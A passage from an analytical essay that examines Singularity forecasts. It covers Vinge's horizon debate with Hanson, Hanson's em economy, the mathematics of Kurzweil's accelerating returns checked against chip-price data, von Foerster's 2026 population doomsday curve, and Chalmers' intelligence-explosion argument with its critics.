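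Hal Finney, a computer programmer who joined the mailing list discussion, thought that even insects can predict more than the black-hole comparison suggests. A butterfly flies away from large animals, which works quite well against people who might catch it, even though it understands nothing about human life. The example is only partly encouraging, because evolution had a very long time to fit butterflies to a world of large animals, and people will have had no such time to adapt to superhuman minds.

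Nielsen pointed out that predictions can also rule things out. A superhuman mind still could not send a signal faster than light, and some computing problems would take it impractically long to solve. He was much less sure that anyone could predict how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought its creators would choose its values, so a forecaster could list the values that influential people were likely to hold and work out what world each would lead to. This addresses the missing information in the chess example, but it assumes that the creators succeed, and he conceded that a serious mistake could produce a machine with values nobody intended. Bostrom also pointed out that if nothing about the later world is knowable, nobody has any reason to try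 to make the Singularity go well, because nobody can tell which present actions would help.

More had no doubt that human-level machines would arrive, but he expected even superhuman ones to need money and the cooperation of slower organisations, so he thought the world would change quickly without a sudden break. Brin placed the Singularity in a long tradition of transcendental dreams, but admitted that he thought it highly likely, partly because the alternative was too awful to accept.

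Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer to Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He could imagine a mind that processed vast amounts of information unconsciously but whose decision-making part was not much deeper than a person. He also said that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and that if the transition was slow, such speculation would be a matter of life and death.

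By 7 September, Hanson was satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and was content with "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson now thought the real dispute was about timing. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that their descendants a billion years from now might be very hard to imagine. But Vinge was proposing that superhuman machines would appear within decades and cause a change that large within a few more years. Hanson asked for an argument for this. When Vinge's next reply did not provide one, Hanson gave up and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

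### A forecast from ordinary economics

Hanson later wrote the kind of forecast that the strong claim rules out. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of "ems", working computer copies of particular human brains. In *Chace on Age of Em*, his answer to a critic, he dates the start of this era to the point when ems become cheaper than humans for most jobs. He takes what economists and other researchers know about people and asks what would follow if employers could copy their workers.

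Wages are a good example, because the prediction uses ordinary supply and demand even though the workers are emulated minds, or ems. Today, a firm that needs more skilled workers has to wait for people to learn the skill, which keeps pay high. A firm could copy a skilled em at once. As long as an em earned more than it cost to run, somebody could profit by making another, so copying would continue until wages fell to roughly that cost. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that most ems would earn just enough to pay for their energy and rent their hardware.

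Hanson also predicts that nearly all ems would be copies of about 1,000 people, and that owners would delete most of these copies after a short task. Humans would live comfortably on the margins. The em economy would double at least every month, compared with about every fifteen years for the world economy in 2016. At that rate it would grow about 17-million-fold in two years, roughly how long Hanson expects the era to last.

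He takes the growth rate partly from history. In Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015), he says growth sped up more than a hundredfold when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. Another such jump would cut a doubling time of fifteen years to less than two months. But two jumps are very few to extrapolate from. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), insisted that political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks are too numerous for the world economy ever to double even once a year.

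In another post for Econlib, Caplan makes a more important objection, to Hanson's method. Hanson often argues that because ems are copies of humans, they will typically behave as humans typically do. But he also says that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asks why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people available. If they did, facts about typical humans would be a poor guide to ems. This is a serious problem for Hanson, because the competition that pushes wages down in his account would also push employers to choose unusual people.

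In an interview reported in Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. Even a forecast made of reasonable predictions can have odds this low, because ten independent predictions, each with an even chance of being right, would all come true about once in a thousand tries. In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the transhumanist researcher Anders Sandberg, who had also commented in 1998, expected the book to become a classic partly because it contained so much to disagree with. People could hardly disagree in that way if nothing beyond the horizon could be predicted.

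Still, the book does not get very far past Vinge's horizon. Ems are human minds that run fast, which Vinge would call weakly superhuman. Hanson can apply economics to them because they still want recognisably human things. His scenario depends on ems arriving before other kinds of AI take the same jobs, which looks much less likely in 2026 than it did in 2016.

### Describing the unknowable

Techno-utopians especially need to see past the Singularity, because they promise that life there will be good. In his comment for the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky was asked what life would be like afterwards and answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question, yet he said yes when asked whether the Singularity was a good thing. He reasoned that superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out what is good, and more likely to act on it. But that is a prediction about how those minds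 will behave, and it depends on there being moral truths for them to find. He admitted that if morality is arbitrary, his position could be suicidal.

Kurzweil's reply to Kelly was that people can reason about what lies beyond the horizon. He had already argued this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), where he wrote that people have "sufficient powers of abstraction" to do so. He had found it difficult when he wrote his first book in the 1980s, but changed his mind after two more decades of thinking. He then predicts that most human experience will move into virtual reality, and that by 2100 machine intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence.

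In the *Epilogue* (2005) to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil asks how brains limited to 10¹⁹ calculations per second can imagine what a civilisation capable of 10⁶⁰ will think and do in 2099. But to give the figure of 10⁶⁰, he must already have made a prediction about what lies beyond the horizon.

Abstraction is a good answer to the strong claim that nothing can be predicted beyond the horizon. A weak chess player uses it to predict the winner, and Nielsen used it to set limits on any future machine. It can also support a rough estimate of future computing power if the growth curve holds. But Kurzweil's most comforting prediction, about what the new minds will want, needs more than abstraction. He expects them to seem like "transcendent servants" to people who remain biological, and to meet those people's wishes using a trivial part of their power. His reason is that the new intelligence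 will grow out of human designs, but that origin is weak evidence that it will be loyal, as Vinge's doubts about fellow-feeling suggest.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil adds that people will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as the change happens. That may be true, but it does not help anyone judge the forecast now.

Kurzweil can therefore make forecasts, but only because he gives up the idea of a horizon. The future is still unusually hard to predict, and each of his predictions needs its own evidence, just as a prediction about next year's economy would. Believers who keep the horizon have no more reason to expect immortality than extinction, because on their view nobody can know anything about what lies beyond it.

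## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and its forecasts

Kurzweil takes his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which says that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. Engineers, for example, use existing computers to design faster ones. In his 2001 essay on the law, Kurzweil adds that people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes cheaper and more useful, so the rate of growth itself goes up. He thinks biological evolution sped up in the same way and that technology continues that evolution.

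Kurzweil wrote that the pace of progress was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. (A steady doubling every decade gives about 15,000, but he expected the doubling to get faster too.) It isn't clear what a year of progress is, though. Progress in general has no unit like calculations per dollar, so his law is much easier to test for computers than for history.

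### From S-curves to a longer exponential

Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology follows an S-shaped curve, like the number of rabbits in a new country, which grows until food runs short and then levels off. He claims that when one method of computing reaches its limits, another takes over, and that the S-curves join into a longer exponential curve.

Kurzweil counts five methods of computing so far: electromechanical calculators like those used for the 1890 US census, machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought in 49 machines from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and be followed by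 three-dimensional circuits.

To explain why a successor technology should arrive on time, Kurzweil (2010) argues in *How My Predictions Are Faring* that the end of one method creates pressure to find the next. When engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller and cheaper in the 1950s, they had a strong reason to develop transistors. This explains the past well, but strong demand does not guarantee that a successor exists. Airliners got much faster when jets replaced propellers, but they have flown at about the same speed since the 1960s.

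Kurzweil would say that aircraft are not information technology. In 2010 he wrote that the law applies only to information technology, and gave the number of blades on a razor as an example of something that has not kept growing exponentially. In 2001 he had said that the law applied to all technology. The narrower law is easier to defend, but it makes the promise of long life depend on whether medicine counts as an information technology. Kurzweil says it does, now that biologists can read the genome. In his 2024 book, he reports that the cost of sequencing a person's genome has fallen by about 99.997 per cent since 2005. The cost of data about the body has fallen as the law predicts, but cures still have to work in the body. In 2001 Kurzweil also expected that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year, and nothing like that has happened.

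The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, makes a more general objection. He argues that a chain of S-curves has an S-curve of its own, so the whole chain levels off too. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that remains:

X(t) = M / (1 + exp(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. Early on, the curve is almost the same as the exponential M·exp(a(t − t₀)). The exponential is only 15 per cent higher when the curve reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, and by then less than an eightfold increase remains.

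A long exponential record does not prove that the growth will continue. It also doesn't reveal the ceiling, because a higher ceiling with a later midpoint produces almost the same early data. Modis, for example, thought internet use in the United States had levelled off at 72 per cent of the population, but more than nine in ten Americans now use the internet.

### The model of 2001

The essay contains a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = C₁W, and that people add to their knowledge in proportion to the computing power they have, dW/dt = C₂V. Put together, these give

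dW/dt = C₁C₂W

Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀·exp(C₁C₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge people started with. V grows at the same rate.

Next he lets spending on computers grow exponentially as well, in proportion to exp(rt). Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending multiplied by V, which gives

W′/W = k·exp(rt)

The left side is the growth rate of knowledge, which now rises exponentially. Solving the equation gives W = W₀·exp((k/r)(exp(rt) − 1)), an exponential inside an exponential. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth.

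However, the simplified formula that he prints is not a double exponential. It reads V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t). Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so this equals Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). With t² in the exponent, the growth rate rises only in proportion to time: in year 100 it is twice what it was in year 50. This is a slip in the algebra and does no damage to the forecasts, because the formula Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines is a true double exponential:

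calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900, the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, or one calculation in a little over a day. For 2000, it is 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second. For 2023, 3.4^1.23 is about 4.505, so the exponent is 16.03 and $1,000 should buy 1.1 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. For 2026, the exponent is 17.04 and the result is 1.1 × 10¹⁷. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and less than 11 months in 2026.

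Kurzweil put the human brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, one of several competing estimates. From this figure, he predicted that a brain's worth of computing would cost $1,000 in about 2023 and one cent in about 2037. By about 2049, he predicted, $1,000 would buy the computing power of ten billion brains.

### What $1,000 buys now

The research group Epoch AI estimates how much computing power AI chips provide for their price. It measures this in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so dividing by eight gives the number of operations on 8-bit numbers.

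| | Kurzweil's formula, per $1,000 | AI chips sold, per $1,000 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10¹³ (first quarter) | about 150-fold |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ (end of 2025) | about 600-fold |

This is a little unfair to Kurzweil. For his figures from 2000 on, he assumed that computers would mostly do neural-network calculations, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. AI chips are designed for neural networks, so they probably already include much of that saving. If the full hundredfold saving is counted again, the 2026 shortfall is about sixfold. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 removes nearly half of that, and Google's cheapest chip is about two and a half times better value than the average, though Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays to have it made. With all these allowances, the forecast is nearly right. On the other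 hand, Epoch AI uses the chips' theoretical top speeds and leaves out the cost of the servers around them.

The growth rate is a better test, because most of these allowances apply equally at the start and the end. Kurzweil's formula rises tenfold between 2023 and 2026. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a likely range of 36 to 66 per cent. At 49 per cent a year, it doubles in about 1.7 years and grows about 3.3-fold in three.

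Over a longer period, Nvidia's GB300 chip is about 37 times better value than the P100 of 2016, which also means a doubling roughly every 1.7 years. Kurzweil's own recent figures also show slower growth than his old formula predicted. In 2024 he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had in 2005, whereas the formula gives about 220,000 times by 2023. He now says that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. In 2001 he stressed that his graph curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, but in 2024 he described the trend as roughly a straight line.

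Computing power per dollar has grown exponentially for more than eighty years, which is impressive, but the growth rate has not kept rising exponentially as Kurzweil predicted. If growth stays at the pace Epoch AI measured, $1,000 will buy the computing power he estimated for a human brain in about 2037, when he expected it to cost one cent. The computing power of ten billion brains, which he expected $1,000 to buy in 2049, would not be available at that price until the 2090s.

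The recent boom also tests the feedback in Kurzweil's model, in which more spending should speed up improvement. Spending on the chips that Epoch AI follows rose from about $39 billion in 2023 to $196 billion in 2025, after inflation. Chips bought in 2024 were 23 per cent better value than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 were 91 per cent better value than those bought in 2024. The 2025 jump fits Kurzweil's model, but it came largely from buyers switching to one new generation of Nvidia chips, and there is no sign of lasting acceleration over nine years.

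According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, developers have increased the computing used to train the leading language models about fivefold a year since 2020. Cheaper chips account for only a small part of this, since the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Kurzweil expected computing to become so cheap that a machine with the computing power of a human brain would be an ordinary purchase. Instead, a few companies have paid enormous sums for computing. A budget that grows 3.5-fold a year multiplies by more than 500 in five years, so this growth cannot go on for very long.

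### Counting the milestones of history

Kurzweil argues that history as a whole is speeding up, not just computing, and his "Countdown to Singularity" chart is meant to show this. Kelly objects to the chart's logarithmic scale, and the choice of milestones is a further problem. People remember recent events in more detail, so almost any list will be crowded at the modern end. Kurzweil responded by combining lists from many sources, which reduces the influence of any one author's taste but does not remove a bias common to all the lists.

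Modis had assembled 28 of these milestones, each a cluster of events, from thirteen sources, and Kurzweil used the data in his 2005 book. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, draws the opposite conclusion from them. He assumes that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all the milestones are equally important, then

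ΔC = I / ΔT

where ΔC is the added complexity, I the shared importance and ΔT the gap before the next milestone. Halving the gap doubles the complexity. An exponential curve and the bell-shaped slope of an S-curve fit the results about equally well, except at the most recent point, which the exponential overshoots.

The exponential and the S-curve make very different predictions. After the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, a milestone Modis dates to 1995, the exponential predicted further milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. The S-curve predicted one in 2033 and another in 2078. Looking back in 2021, Modis saw no new milestones. This is a fair test of Kurzweil's version too, because if the pace of change doubles every decade and one such milestone occurred between 1950 and 1995, about five more should have occurred by 2021.

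But the test depends on which developments count as milestones. An enthusiast could name the smartphone, deep learning, gene editing, mRNA vaccines and the chatbot, and claim that all five milestones had arrived. Modis would reply that his 1950 milestone combines DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, and that a smartphone is not as important. The method can't settle the disagreement because it assumes that milestones are equally important. The "complexity" on his graph is therefore only the inverse of the time between them.

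His later work shows how much this leaves to judgment. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years before his S-curve had placed the next one. He narrows the list to 14 human milestones, drawn partly from 25 ChatGPT suggestions that he checked and edited, and the new curve puts the following milestone around 2050 to 2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, suggests that complexity may be at its peak now, though he calls the milestone method "necessarily approximate". He is right to be careful, because these lists cannot show that history is about to slow down or that it is heading for a Singularity.

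### The complexity brake

In a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves questioned a different part of the argument. They argued that fast hardware is useless without the right software, and that writing software with human abilities would require a scientific understanding of how the brain thinks. Such understanding does not double every year or two. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake", and they did not expect a Singularity by 2045.

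Kurzweil's model assumes that twice the computing power produces new knowledge twice as fast. If discoveries get harder, the rate might instead grow only with the square root of computing power. With computing power proportional to knowledge, W, dW/dt is then proportional to √W, and W eventually grows in proportion to t². Knowledge keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so there is no explosion. The law therefore depends on how quickly problems get harder, which cannot be determined for neuroscience from the past growth of computers.

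Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month, saying that Allen had greatly overestimated the complexity of the brain's design. He argued that the genome, which contains the instructions for building a brain, compresses to only about 50 million bytes, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times. This is a good argument against the idea that scientists must work out every connection separately. But short instructions can be very hard to understand. The genome also needs a living cell and a growing body to build a brain, and much of what matters in an adult brain comes from experience.

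AI developers have since trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text and, without a theory of the brain, built systems that can do much of what Allen thought would require one. The brake may still apply to uploading, because copying a particular brain requires knowing which of its details matter.

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned journalist, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that exponential trends end, and that Moore's law was never a law of nature, since chip companies worked hard and spent heavily to keep it going. Kurzweil had addressed a similar objection in 2001, quoting Randy Isaac of IBM, who suspected that the trend was only "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil replied that computing had been getting cheaper since before the chip industry existed. That answers Isaac about the past, but not Becker's point about the future. Kurzweil admits that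 physics sets a limit on computing. In 2001 he wrote that computing would not approach this limit in the 21st century, but in 2010 he expected it to reach the limit late in the century.

### How the dated forecasts have done

| Forecast | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | The thirty years ended in March 2023 without a superhuman mind |
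| Vinge, 1993: he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030 | Open for four more years |
| Kurzweil, 1999: an AI passes the Turing test, by writing as a person would, by 2029 | Open; he repeated it in 2005 and 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 2001: robots the size of blood cells are viable by 2030 and scan brains from inside | Open, but far off; in 2024 he wrote of nanotechnology "maturing" during the 2030s |
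| Kurzweil, 2005: the Singularity around 2045 | Open; he kept the date in 2024 |

The Turing test forecast now looks good. Kurzweil recalls that many critics in 2005 thought his timetable too optimistic, but in 2026 a date of 2029 for human-level AI seems reasonable and might even be late. Epoch AI's index of AI ability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. People could still dispute the result, because Turing never said exactly how to run the test. Kurzweil has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil calls much harder than other versions.

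Forecasts whose dates have passed give a fuller record, but assessments of them differ widely. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009 in detail. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an early self-assessment in which he counted 108 forecasts and judged 102 correct or essentially correct. By October 2010 he counted 147 forecasts in the same book, with 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups together give his well-known score of 86 per cent. He counted forecasts that were a few years early as essentially correct, arguing that the book gave dates by decade.

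Kurzweil also interpreted his own predictions generously. He marked as correct his prediction that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry" because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small music players as pins. He counted displays that project images onto the eye because some existed, mainly for soldiers and other specialists. A reader in 1999 would have pictured something else, though each interpretation is defensible because he had not said that everybody would own one.

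Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the book's account of 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. They judged 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers was harsher, judging 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance for forecasts of this kind, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. The comparison with chance was only an impression, since nobody knows how often an ordinary well-informed person would have been right.

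The score also depends on how you divide a text into separate predictions. Kurzweil predicted that long-distance roads would be intelligent and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so the forecast got half marks because local roads were still mostly conventional.

The same book also has a chapter on 2019. In 2020 *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* asked volunteers to mark a forecast true only if it was true in 2019, ignoring the effects of Covid-19, and to give no extra credit for boldness. Thirty-four people judged 105 statements. They rated statements plainly false about half the time, and true or weakly true only about a quarter of the time. They agreed unanimously on five statements, all rated false and all about lifelike virtual reality, such as the prediction that phone calls would routinely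 include three-dimensional images. They gave the best mark to the prediction that there would still be a human underclass.

Kurzweil's longer-range forecasts did worse, as you would expect if he was often right about the direction of change but too early with the date. Some of his forecasts for 2019, such as usable machine translation in conversation, came true only shortly before the deadline. A reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil did much better on software than on hardware and biology, where he expected too much change. If that pattern continues, his success with AI is a poor guide to the rest of his timetable, because tiny robots in the brain and an end to ageing depend on hardware and biology.

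## Feedback, and growth that would reach infinity

None of Kurzweil's curves reaches infinity, not even his double exponential. Some growth laws do, on a date you can calculate, and a few writers on the Singularity had that kind of growth in mind. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on how strongly it feeds back on itself.

In Kurzweil's simplest model, knowledge W grows exponentially, in proportion to its own size:

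dW/dt = kW, which gives W = W₀·exp(kt)

where W₀ is the starting amount and k a constant. Now suppose that W grows in proportion to its square:

dW/dt = kW², which gives W = W₀ / (1 − kW₀t)

The denominator falls to zero at t = 1/(kW₀), so W becomes infinite at that time. This hyperbolic growth has a mathematical singularity, of the same kind as 1/x at zero.

If two quantities both start out growing at 10 per cent a year, one exponentially and the other hyperbolically, the exponential one keeps doubling about every seven years. The hyperbolic one doubles after five years, again after another two and a half, and again after another one and a quarter. An infinite number of doublings fit into ten years, because 5 + 2½ + 1¼ + ... adds up to 10.

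In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed that growth reaches infinity with any power of W above 1, not only the square. With a power of 1.5, the growth above would reach infinity in twenty years. With 1.01 it would take a thousand years, and with exactly 1 it would never get there. Moravec also found that a law slightly stronger than proportional growth, dx/dt = x(1 + ln x), gives a double exponential but no infinity. A small change in the assumed feedback can therefore determine whether a model contains a singularity.

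### Machines that design faster machines

The shortest argument for a literal Singularity comes from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes. Computing speed doubles every two years. Once machines as capable as human researchers take over the design work, it doubles every two years of their working time. But they run on the computers they design, so after the first doubling they finish two years' work in one year, then in six months, then in three. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... adds up to 4, speed becomes infinite four years after machines match people.

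Yudkowsky used the same argument that November on the Extropians' mailing list. Hanson had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky answered that extra smartness was unnecessary, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". Hanson replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the continued doubling needed a more detailed argument. Hanson was right about the doubling, because the two-year doublings of Moore's law took new factories and ever more engineers as well as time to think. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete.

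Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already worked out a version that included money. He used two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, with artificial researchers included and the human community counted as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of size 1 would double x every four years. More researchers make computers cheaper faster, and cheaper computers buy more researchers. Combining the equations gives

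dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

and the c² makes the community infinite at a finite date. In 1985 Solomonoff guessed that hardware to match one human brain cost $10 million, and that forty years of falling prices would bring the cost of ten thousand such machines down to $100 million. If somebody then spent $10 million a year on them, the infinity would arrive in about 11 years. Spending ten times as much would bring it forward only to about four and a half years, and spending a tenth as much would delay it to about 21.

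Solomonoff did not believe growth would reach infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations no longer hold, and he most doubted the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He instead expected growth of at least a hundredfold, and compared the effect to receiving relativity, aircraft, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year.

Moravec's earlier note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), assumes that the gains from useful discoveries multiply. A better sorting method might halve the work while a better circuit doubles the speed. Computing power V would then grow exponentially with knowledge W. If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, computing power follows an ordinary Moore's law. If computers make the discoveries instead, at a rate proportional to V, then V = −1/t, which goes to infinity as time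 t approaches 0.

Moravec called his assumption "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker versions, and growth still reached infinity until he made power proportional to knowledge, as Kurzweil assumed. Growth reached infinity again when he set power equal to the square of knowledge (V = W²). There is no unit for the world's knowledge, so nobody can measure which of these assumptions is right.

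### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

One hyperbola did come from data. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an article in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

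N is the number of people and t the year. On the date in the title, N becomes infinite.

Most species grow more slowly as they become crowded, but the three chose this kind of curve because people can communicate, so a larger population might cooperate better against nature and grow faster. If the growth rate rises in proportion to N, then dN/dt is proportional to N². Brad Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the best fit was very close to N².

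The formula fitted the estimates to within about 7 per cent on average. The three wrote that Napoleon could have used it to predict the date within thirty years. They gave the date an uncertainty of five and a half years, so naming an exact Friday, which was also von Foerster's birthday, was at least partly a joke. Time magazine still described him as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race". Von Foerster thought people would be squeezed to death rather than starve, because technology would keep them fed.

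| Year | Formula (billions) | World population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

For more than three decades, the actual population was higher than the formula predicted. It fell behind in the 1990s because the formula requires a growth rate of roughly one divided by the number of years left. That meant 1.7 per cent in 1970 but 14 per cent in 2020, far faster than humans can reproduce. Actual growth peaked at about 2.1 per cent around 1970 and then slowed, mainly because birth rates fell, as the fact-checkers at Faktoje (2024) explain. On the predicted Friday, the population was about 8.3 billion.

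More people produced more ideas, which produced more food, which supported more people. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. An essay on the SSC Podcast (2019) treats this as a singularity that was already under way and was then cancelled. It suggests that AI could restart the loop, because money could then buy more researchers without anyone having to raise them.

The forecast failed even though the curve fit past data well, and that fit may also be less impressive than it looked. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Victor Yakovenko used data up to 2023 and found that population growth was roughly exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700. His hyperbola would reach infinity in 2030.

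Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, extended the method to the world's economic output and to stock prices. Simple curves reached infinity in 2078 for population and in 2067 or 2068 for two American share indices. They then added oscillations that speed up as the critical date approaches, and settled on 2052, plus or minus ten years. The data clearly show faster than exponential growth over long periods, but they don't determine the date precisely, since population curves with assumed dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the acceleration.

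Johansen and Sornette took the infinity as a sign of a coming change of regime, and thought the peak in population growth showed that the change had begun. Their reading is more sensible than predicting an infinite population, but it is hard to disprove because either a slowdown or an explosion would count as a change of regime. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* finds similar curves in lists of historical milestones, with infinities near 2029 for Kurzweil's list and 2027 for one by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. These curves add little evidence because they depend on which events the list-makers chose.

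### Good's explosion, step by step

An intelligence explosion does not need infinity. It only needs enough rounds of improvement to leave people far behind. Chalmers rebuilds Good's argument with three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than any human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

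1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each step also assumes that nothing, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, stops capable minds from using their abilities. He thought the most likely obstacle was deliberate prevention or a lack of motivation. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, they thought the American government would not try one, because a foreign power might then develop such minds first.

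The first premise is much safer now than it was in 2010, when Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. His case for the second assumes that AI will come from a method people can extend. Human reproduction is not such a method, because getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Machine learning is, because developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Brain copying is more like reproduction, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Uploading would therefore not start an intelligence explosion by itself, though many fast copies of good researchers might.

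The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level at the 49th improvement. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

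Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in ability let Turing design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, answers that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. The objection is strong because the explosion needs the thesis to hold through many generations, and one early success is poor evidence for that.

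Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. It requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that increase with it. He thinks the ability to do science is more likely to increase in this way than the ability to be happy, which is a problem for anyone who expects the intelligence explosion to bring a utopia.

### Harder problems and slow experiments

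Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up with Moore's law only by putting far more effort into research. He argues that machine researchers would have the same trouble, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

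The best reply is that diminishing returns can still be large enough to support an explosion. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) ask whether doubling the research input more than doubles the output. Chips, Thorstad's example of declining productivity, easily meet this condition. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of output.

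Suppose each doubling of total research effort, E, produces r doublings in the power of AI, and AI does all the research. Then

dE/dt is proportional to E^r

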